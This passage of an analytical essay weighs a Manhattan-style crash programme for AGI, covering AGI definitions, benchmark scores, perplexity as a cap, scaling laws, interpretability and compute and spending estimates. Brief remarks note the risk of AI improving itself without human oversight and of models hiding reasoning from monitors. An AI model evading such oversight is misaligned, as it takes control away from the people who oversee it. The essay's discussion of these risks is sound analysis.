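| Legg, full AGI | Cover the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories | No, though they have managed some of the feats |
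| Hassabis | Match people across the range of cognitive abilities; as a test, work out general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | Not yet, going by his own forecast |
| The Commission | Equal people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest minds at every task | No |

The argument over OpenAI's definition is almost a year old. Planned Obsolescence reports that the policy writer Dean Ball called Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, basically AGI, or at least good enough to meet OpenAI's definition. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagreed, including the newsletter's author, who also called for clearer milestones. Both views fit the definition because it doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs or most of the value they produce, or whether it includes manual work.

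Astra's results illustrate the same problem. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores suggest that AI systems may not reach Legg's two grades of AGI in order. A system could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and still be unreliable at office work that most people can do. The scores do not compare Astra with people, however, so they cannot show that it falls short of Legg's minimal AGI.

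A model's score on a benchmark can even depend on the software it is tested with. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the software the organisers use for every developer's models and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

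It is also unclear what should count as one system. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and the company used Astra to formalise and check the proof. As AGI Society notes, an ability demonstrated across several systems does not necessarily belong to each of them. But an employer who could use all of them together might not care which system had which ability.

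Hassabis's test seems more precise, but nobody could give it to the current leading models because they learned general relativity from their training data. A developer would have to train a new model on writing from before 1912. Far less text survives from that period than from modern times, so a failure might be due more to the shortage of data than to a lack of ability. A pass would also leave much of his definition untested, because a model that is brilliant at physics may be poor at other things.

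Researchers have tried to define AGI with a fixed score. *A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as its standard and measures ten domains of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, with tests that psychologists developed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Long-term memory storage was an especially weak point. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. A programme could adopt either standard and would then have a clear stopping point. But it would have chosen that point itself, and someone with another definition could reasonably deny that it had reached AGI.

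### No end date and no stopping point

The lack of a test for AGI most obviously weakens forecasts based on the bomb. The interval from fission to the bomb ends at Trinity, on an undisputed date. An interval for AI needs an end as well as a beginning. If it runs from the scaling laws of January 2020 to when Huang and Brockman spoke, it lasts six years and eight months, one month longer than the interval for the bomb. A supporter of the analogy could count that close match as a success.

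How well the analogy fits depends on which of Legg's definitions of AGI is used. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, and the interval would be eleven to fourteen years. Measured from the same starting point, the interval can therefore match the bomb timeline or be about twice as long.

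Even forecasters who define their terms can face complaints about their definitions. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus credits Legg with clearly defining AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do. But he accuses Legg of having quietly lowered the bar since they discussed the term in public the year before.

The Commission's definition of AGI contains two standards, which would cause practical problems for a crash programme. A contractor would have a reason to claim payment under the easier standard, while an agency that wanted to keep its budget would have a reason to insist on the harder one. The government would also find it hard to tell whether it had won the race. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet bomb test, but if China announced AGI, American officials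 would have to argue about the definition before they could decide whether to believe it.

This is a serious objection to a programme for "AGI", but a milder one to heavy government spending on AI, because Congress could fund data centres or security without defining AGI. It could not, however, cite the Manhattan Project as a model for knowing when the work is finished.

### A narrower goal

A government could avoid the problem by choosing a narrower target. Martin and Halina anticipate this and accept that systems built for one task usually have clear criteria, such as beating the best human player. But they object that the comparison is then about a particular program and no longer about AGI. Their objection is fair if the narrow task is recognising faces or guiding missiles.

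This objection is weaker if the task is AI research. A system that could do all of that work might go on to build AGI, however people defined it, so a programme could aim to automate research and leave the definition for later. Progress towards that goal is also partly measurable. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. A programme could set a target for this measure, such as a full year in which AI led all the research.

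In practice the measurement is much less clear than a bomb test. Even after its weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to read it. People can also disagree about who "led" a piece of work if a person chose the question and an AI system did everything else.

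This reply largely works for a crash programme, which would at least have a definite goal to fund, but it helps a forecaster less. The date when AI takes over AI research is the date of AGI only if one quickly leads to the other. Choosing this goal also raises the problem of oversight. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. A programme would therefore need to specify the oversight as well as the automation, and the oversight is harder to measure.

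### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI offered a different kind of substitute in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict.

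To measure this, a developer records the probability the model gives to each next piece of text in a passage it has not seen. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale. Recent models are below 0.8, where Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear.

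Pachocki wants each company to promise not to pass a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders called for agreed limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each step up. Pachocki's proposal bears on Martin and Halina's objection because a number that can mark where to pause could in principle also mark where to finish.

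Kaplan replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. Companies can change their loss figure by changing their training data or the format of the evaluation. A cap on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

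His examples support the first point well. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149, so judging by loss would have placed the less capable model nearer to AGI. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was a far better system.

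Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress the measure misses. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On these figures, a model released two years after another with the same perplexity would be about a year of frontier progress ahead. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap gave companies more reason to improve them in other ways.

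He also gives an example of how a company could cheat. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was, because it would give zero probability to any text containing one. This matters more when perplexity is used to slow AI development than when it is used as a target, because a company trying to reach AGI has no reason to make its model look worse.

Perplexity is still worth tracking because it gives a company a steady measure of one large part of its progress. Kaplan warns, however, that each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Perplexity is much less useful as a definition of AGI, because somebody would have to choose what value counts as AGI.

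The Manhattan Project also had a proxy for progress, the kilograms of enriched uranium produced at Oak Ridge. Groves could use it because his physicists knew from the theory of the chain reaction roughly how much a bomb needed. By contrast, Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

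## Second objection: the physics was known

A crash programme with a clear target can still fail if its researchers don't understand what they are trying to build. This is the first of Martin and Halina's five objections. They consider it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. They argue that by 1942 physicists had studied atoms and nuclei for half a century, and the project needed very little new physics. (They date the discovery of the neutron to 1930, but James Chadwick discovered it in 1932.) AI researchers have no such foundation, because nobody understands the principles behind intelligence in machines or animals. Martin and Halina conclude that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment in AI than it was in the bomb.

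Their account of 1942 is broadly right but oversimplified. Physicists still had a lot to find out, and the gaps in their knowledge were different from those AI researchers face now.

### What physicists did not know in 1942

The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar agrees with Martin and Halina about the science. In his Scientific American article *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, he writes that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by the summer of 1942. After that, most of the work was engineering and chemistry. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of nuclear theory, had thought separating uranium isotopes would be impossible without turning the whole United States into a factory.

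Ord's history complicates the claim that the physics was known. He compares programmes in five countries. Physicists in all five knew about fission from 1939, but they made different mistakes, some of which lasted for years.

| Question | Who got it wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Would a bomb work with slow neutrons? | The Americans for two years, and probably the Germans | The British corrected the Americans |
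| Does graphite slow neutrons well enough for a reactor? | The British and the Germans, who both measured it incorrectly | The Americans corrected the British, while the Germans relied on scarce heavy water |
| Which arrangement of uranium makes a reactor run? | The Soviets, who considered only an even mixture, and the Germans, who mostly used layers | The Soviets corrected their mistake after spying on the Allies in 1943; the Germans first tried the best layout in February 1945 |
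| Can centrifuges separate uranium? | The Americans, British and Soviets, who all gave up on them | Small teams made them work after the war, about 50 times as efficiently as other methods |

The mistake about neutrons shows how a physicist could know the theory and still miss something basic. A bomb that relies on slow neutrons fizzles, because the heat has time to push the uranium atoms apart before many have split. The Americans could have worked this out from what they already knew, but slow neutrons seemed the natural choice because uranium absorbs them more readily than fast ones.

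Implosion was a harder problem. Jogalekar points out that until then, people had thought of explosives only as a way to blow things apart. Ord doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suggests that the project was lucky to learn late that a plutonium gun would not work, because its leaders might have given up on plutonium if they had known earlier that it required implosion.

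So Martin and Halina understate how much thinking remained to be done in 1942. But physicists had a reliable theory of what happens when a neutron hits a nucleus, and they could use it to recover from surprises. In September 1944 the first full-size reactor at Hanford started up and then shut down within a day. Physicists soon traced the fault to xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, and the operators overcame it by loading more uranium.

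The theory also helped physicists predict the behaviour of things nobody had yet made. According to Ord, the Americans worked out in May 1940 that element 94, later named plutonium, should work in a bomb. Seaborg's group first isolated it the following year. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), is struck by how much easier the bomb was to predict than to build. He notes that the government approved the project largely on pen-and-paper calculations. Nobody had yet demonstrated a chain reaction, and only tiny quantities of uranium-235 and plutonium existed.

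Barak is slightly generous when he says that physicists could get the bomb right to within an order of magnitude. Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass by a factor of at least fifty, although the MAUD committee's estimate of ten kilograms was much closer. Ord adds that governments did not know even roughly how much a bomb would cost, or whether it would take years or decades. He compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. The bomb was still a gamble in 1942, but a physicist could explain on paper why it ought to work.

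Barak sees no equivalent in AI. People can forecast near-term scores on particular benchmarks fairly well, but they struggle to say what those scores will mean in the world. One of his readers compared AI today to nuclear fission discovered before Newton.

### When more money brings a technology sooner

Levin and Maas tried to work out when a field is ready for a crash programme. They use the term "surface area" for how far a problem can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a few brilliant people to make one discovery after another, and hiring thousands more would not help. Separating uranium had a large surface area because once engineers had a method that worked, they could build more of the same machines.

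They say a technology is on the "runway" when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a massive engineering effort could complete it within several years. They count an effort as massive if it takes roughly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, which they put at about $80 billion a year in 2020.

To illustrate this, Levin and Maas imagine that in 1932 the American government had devoted 40% of GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics, a hundred times the share it spent on the bomb in 1944. They think it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. The neutron had only just been discovered and nobody knew about fission, so officials would not have known what to spend the money on.

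That seems right about the bomb, but more money might still have brought the discovery of fission forward. If a government had paid twenty laboratories to repeat Fermi's 1934 experiment, which had been misread, and check the chemistry, they might well have discovered fission by 1935 instead of at the end of 1938. Spending before the physics is known can therefore save some time, though much less predictably.

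Levin and Maas describe three positions that AGI research could be in:

- **Approaching the runway.** Researchers still have to make fundamental discoveries, after which a crash programme could succeed.
- **Already on the runway.** The discoveries exist, and developers only need to make systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, very much larger.
- **No runway.** AGI will follow suddenly from one last cheap discovery, so there will never be a stage at which vast spending helps much.

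In 2020 they thought the first was the most likely, because almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI, none had secured even several billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project. They considered the third unlikely because the bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics experiments had all needed large-scale engineering. But that list includes only large engineering projects, so it could hardly have shown otherwise. It leaves out public-key cryptography, for example, which a few researchers invented with little money and which now protects most internet traffic.

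A government can also wrongly believe that it is on the runway. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and planned to demonstrate them in a driverless vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Levin and Maas say that DARPA was pursuing what people would now call AGI, with only a very primitive understanding of what it would involve.

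The initiative is good evidence that capable officials can misjudge the state of a science, but weaker evidence about what a true crash programme would have achieved, because its share of GDP was less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. Levin and Maas argue that even if nine out of ten such attempts are premature, the tenth is worth preparing for. A government deciding whether to fund another attempt would also have to consider the nine premature ones.

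### Six signals, six years later

Levin and Maas proposed six signals that a field is nearing the runway, though they admitted the signals were rough. The evidence on each signal has changed a great deal since 2020.

Levin and Maas looked first for a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. Researchers still have not agreed on one. If Pachocki is right that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict data, the list would be short. Engineers cannot divide that training into separate scientific problems, as Groves did with the bomb, but they can divide the work of supplying it with chips, electricity and data. The missing list therefore matters less than Levin and Maas expected, at least for a programme limited to training larger models.

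The next signal is a production function, a formula for how much progress a given amount of computing power, data or training time will bring. Developers now have such a formula for loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, but not for progress towards AGI.

Levin and Maas also asked how far progress depends on capital, since a rich buyer can double its stock of chips, but hiring twice as many researchers does not produce twice as many ideas. Training GPT-3 used about $12 million worth of computing power. Amazon and Alphabet each spent more than $80 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, although Levin and Maas had assumed that only a few wealthy states could afford a crash programme.

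Money can now buy some of the research as well, because a company that buys more chips can run more copies of the models that help with it. No government could have added physicists that way in 1942. The return on this spending is still poor, however, since Anthropic thinks its overall progress has sped up by much less than the productivity gains its staff report.

A field is also readier for a crash programme if researchers can try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material and two bomb designs. AI developers can improve a model in at least two ways. They can lower its loss in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or add more reinforcement learning afterwards. Figures that oaoage reproduces from Anthropic show how much reinforcement learning can contribute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but scored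 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of about a year's progress at the recent rate.

Ivanov calculates from his results for open models that capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress, if leading closed models behave the same way. Progress might therefore continue at about half its current pace if pretraining stalled. But reinforcement learning is not an independent alternative, because it starts from a pretrained model. By contrast, the Americans would still have had the uranium bomb if implosion had failed in 1945.

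AI's clearest advantage over the bomb project is fast feedback. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every number inside a neural network while it learns, which makes experiments unusually easy to design and repeat. Researchers can also find good training settings on a small model and use them on a large one. Los Alamos could not learn that its plutonium gun design would fail until 1944, when it finally had enough plutonium from a reactor. But feedback is slower on the questions that matter most for AGI, because an ability that appears only in much larger models cannot be tested on a small one.

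Finally, Levin and Maas suggested watching what the best-informed people do. A laboratory that suddenly seeks far more money has probably found a way to use it. In 2020 the notable example was Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in OpenAI over several years. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public.

Secrecy may be informative too. Ord recounts that in 1940 Soviet scientists realised the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists began to disappear from the journals. Anthropic gave a similar hint when it redacted METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." But companies keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, and Pachocki published OpenAI's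 loss figures although he knew they would help competitors see where the company stood.

These signals are weaker evidence than they seem because the people who send them can be mistaken, as DARPA was. Levin and Maas also wanted to watch governments, which have not started a crash programme. But the leading companies are risking far more money than DARPA did, and they have seen years of returns from larger models.

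By these tests, AI in late 2026 is much more likely to be on the runway than it was in 2020. But five of the six tests concern how readily spending improves AI, or who believes that it does. Only the list of sub-problems would show how much AI must improve to become AGI. A field could do well on the other five tests and still lack some essential idea, and a crash programme would then produce excellent AI systems but not AGI.

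### Scaling laws in place of a theory

The strongest reply to Martin and Halina is that engineers can build things they do not understand. The first commercial steam engine ran in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory that explains steam engines. Simon and colleagues make this comparison themselves, and add that people built aeroplanes largely by trial and error before they had a good theory of flight. They say that methods for training neural networks also come mostly from trial and error, and that the theory remains "primitive". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of research on how neural networks work inside, accepts that developers can give a model new abilities just by designing its training, without understanding its mechanisms.

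On this view, developers can plan with scaling laws in the way that Groves planned with nuclear physics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training, though C can also stand for model size or the amount of data. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. A and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. The exponent α determines how quickly the returns diminish.

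The exponent is small for many language models, so developers need many times more computing power for a modest improvement. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. If α is one-sixth, a value that *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) cites from recent theoretical work, halving it takes only 2⁶, or 64, times as much. Planners who mistook one exponent for the other would misjudge the computing power needed to halve the loss by a factor of about 16,000.

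A company can fit the curve to its own smaller models and test it at a hundredth of the cost before paying for a large one. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This gives AI companies an advantage over Groves, who in 1942 committed the government to factories before anyone had run a reactor.

Researchers disagree about why the laws hold. The usual explanation is that the data also follow a power law. A few facts and phrases are very common and a great many are rare, so a model that learns the common ones first improves quickly and then more and more slowly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested whether this is necessary by training small transformers to predict the next step of random walks on a random network of 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks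 followed a power law, but the loss still did. The power law's average squared error was about a seventh of the best exponential curve's for model size, and about a twenty-fourth for the amount of data.

*Neural Scaling Universality* considers the rival idea that the exponents come from general features of how networks learn. It hypothesizes that a better design or better data can lower A but cannot change α. If that is true, a clever discovery gives a developer a one-off gain, and further progress still requires the same proportional increase in resources. If the usual explanation is right, better data might change the exponent itself. The difference matters greatly for a crash programme, which would have to decide how much to spend on chips and how much on research.

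The lack of an explanation also makes it risky to rely on scaling laws beyond the range in which they have been tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the slope can differ between settings, so the law describes local experience and is not a universal theorem. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that scaling laws lack the centuries of precise experiments that support physical laws, but considers scaling laws useful for choosing data, designs and computing budgets. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which accurately predicted the position of Mars but were not enough to work out how to send a spacecraft there. That required Newton's theory, which also applies to objects that have not yet been launched.

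Nuclear theory let the bomb's planners calculate roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed before anyone had built one. AI developers can estimate how much computing power they need to reach a given loss, but they do not know which loss would give them AGI, or whether any would. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach about 0.68 to 0.7 on its logarithmic scale. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that he does not know what those capabilities will be.

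Companies don't even measure perplexity on the same scale, whereas the critical mass of uranium-235 is the same in every country. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic cuts text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which makes each piece easier to predict and lowers the measured perplexity.

Scaling laws do not give a date either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures Pachocki published for 13 models. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. A forecaster who had extended the trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong. The laws may have held throughout, since they relate loss to computing power and not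 to time, but outsiders would need more data to say what changed.

Scaling laws therefore provide some of the predictability that nuclear theory did. They make it much less risky to spend money on a better model, which Martin and Halina did not allow for in 2019, but not much less risky to promise AGI. A government that bought a hundred times today's computing power could be fairly confident of getting a model with a lower loss, but would have to guess whether that model would be AGI.

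### Looking inside the models

Some researchers hope to find the missing principles through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the parts of a trained neural network and explain how they produce its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers' ignorance of how their own systems work is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The people who built steam engines, by contrast, knew what every valve was for. Amodei likens a trained model to a plant that has grown under conditions its developers set.

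Amodei was optimistic at the time. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. In separate work, they had traced how another model combined features to reach an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, that model activated features for "Texas" and then "Austin". But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that the researchers had therefore mapped only a small fraction.

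In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while methods that translate its internal activity into text are working better. The team now concentrates on safety research that could be useful immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

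This supports Martin and Halina's claim that the principles remain unknown, but does not show that they are unknowable. Lindsey's reasons include urgent demand as well as difficulty. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers urgently need other ways to catch bad behaviour.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the outlook is much better than his field had feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. They had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model. He reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He says people can now understand most neurons even in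 models with trillions of parameters, but he presents the larger argument as a working hypothesis.

If Cammarata is right, researchers may soon be able to explain much of what an existing model does. That would help to make AI safer, but they could not predict from it alone what a model ten times larger will be able to do. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology. They hope for a separate theory of how networks learn, which would resemble physics, and believe one is emerging. The managers of a crash programme would need that theory more than an explanation of today's models, because they would have to decide what to build years before they could examine it.

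## How much time a national project could save

Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AGI seldom estimate how much time it would save. Berg and Ho (2025) tried to do so for Epoch AI in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, though they forecast training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and not AGI itself. They concluded that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. That run would be about 500 times the size of the largest one known when they wrote.

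They imagined a project, started by the US government, that pools private companies' chips and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share was about 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, or $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and about 0.8% for NASA during Apollo, or $244 billion a year. Matching shares of GDP makes the modern project far larger than the original. TechRadar, citing Reuters, puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at roughly $36 billion after inflation, which the modern version would spend in under four months.

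### From a budget to a training run

Berg and Ho convert the Apollo-sized budget into FLOP by multiplying seven numbers.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion |
| Fraction of the budget that goes on hardware | 0.8 |
| Three years of purchases, with chips 30% better value each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 |
| Operations per second for each dollar, for Nvidia's H100 chip | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
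| Seconds in a 100-day training run | 8.64 × 10⁶ |
| Fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice | 0.4 |
| Gain from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 |

The product is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP and everything else stayed the same, it would be half that, about 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The larger figure is under 6,000 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that trained GPT-4. Berg and Ho describe it as about 10,000 times, which instead fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

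Their other estimate starts from the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and got about $230 billion of hardware a year, close to the Apollo budget. By the end of 2027 the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, counting newer chips by how many H100s they could replace. Berg and Ho say these chips could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the speeds in the table, the answer is nearer 1.9 × 10²⁹, so reaching the published figure would require a longer run or better use of the chips. The error matters little, because the lower number is almost exactly their headline estimate.

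This route needs hardly any new public money for chips. The government's contribution would be to make companies use their hardware for one purpose.

Berg and Ho calculate that a national project would also need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity to run 27 million H100-equivalents, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations above three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But utilities already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first.

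The 7.4-gigawatt figure looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 29 gigawatts, and two years of the efficiency gains that Berg and Ho expect would reduce that only to about 15. The same calculation using a worldwide estimate in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives at least nine gigawatts. A project could split the run between several regions, but power would be a tighter limit than Berg and Ho suggest.

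### Where the two years come from

The time saved depends on how fast companies would have scaled up by themselves. An earlier study by Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about four times a year and judged a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. Epoch AI now estimates growth of about five times a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table projects compute forward from Grok 4 at four and five times a year and compares the results with a national project that finishes at the end of 2027.

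| Size of run | Time saved if companies grow 4× a year | Time saved if they grow 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP (Manhattan share) | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (Apollo share) | 18 months | 11 months |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (headline) | 22 months | 15 months |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (all chips, as published) | 26 months | 18 months |

The estimate of about two years saved is correct for the headline figure at the slower rate. A project that spent only the same share of GDP as the atomic bomb project would save at most a year.

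Berg and Ho attribute about one year of their two-year saving to pooling. They estimate that putting all the companies' computing power under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much as it has now, which is roughly a year's growth, even if the share of chips used for the biggest run stayed the same. The other year therefore has to come mostly from raising that share, so that nearly every chip in the country is used for a single model for 100 days.

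### Private spending in 2026

Companies now invest a larger share of American GDP in AI than the government spent on either the bomb or Apollo at its peak.

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.8% |
| Data centres, hardware and networking in the US, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1.4% |
| AI investment in the US, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | 1.8% |
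| AI investment in the US, 2027 forecast (Goldman Sachs) | 2.5% |

The 1.4% figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and is up from 0.7% before the boom. To isolate AI, Epoch AI counts only computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend, and it estimates networking spending from market research. The 1.8% figure, or $581 billion, comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and categories, but both are well above Apollo's share and at least three times the bomb's.

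Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to invest as much as $828 billion between them this year, which would be about 2.6% of GDP. But some of that money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI, and Goldman Sachs thinks a similar total overstates American AI investment by about $200 billion. Even so, the first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's (2026) count in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is far more than a full year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to today.

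As a share of GDP, the AI industry spends several times as much as the Manhattan Project did, but no single developer matches the project, and the leading laboratories each spend less than half as much. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or 0.15% of GDP. Anthropic's spending had reached nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

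### What a state could still add

If the government added $244 billion a year to the $581 billion that companies already invest in the United States, the total would rise by 42%. If the largest training runs grew in proportion, they would reach a given size about three months sooner, assuming they otherwise grow fourfold each year. A Manhattan-sized addition of $122 billion would save less than two months.

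Even this may be generous, because a bigger budget would not immediately produce more chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as an increasingly binding constraint. Until manufacturers expanded production, the government would partly be outbidding the companies it was trying to help. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of extra demand on prices.

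Pooling the companies' computing power looks more valuable. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.62 million. Together they had 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's total. At fourfold growth a year, pooling would save about eleven months, close to Berg and Ho's estimate of a year. The estimates for individual companies are rough, and DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

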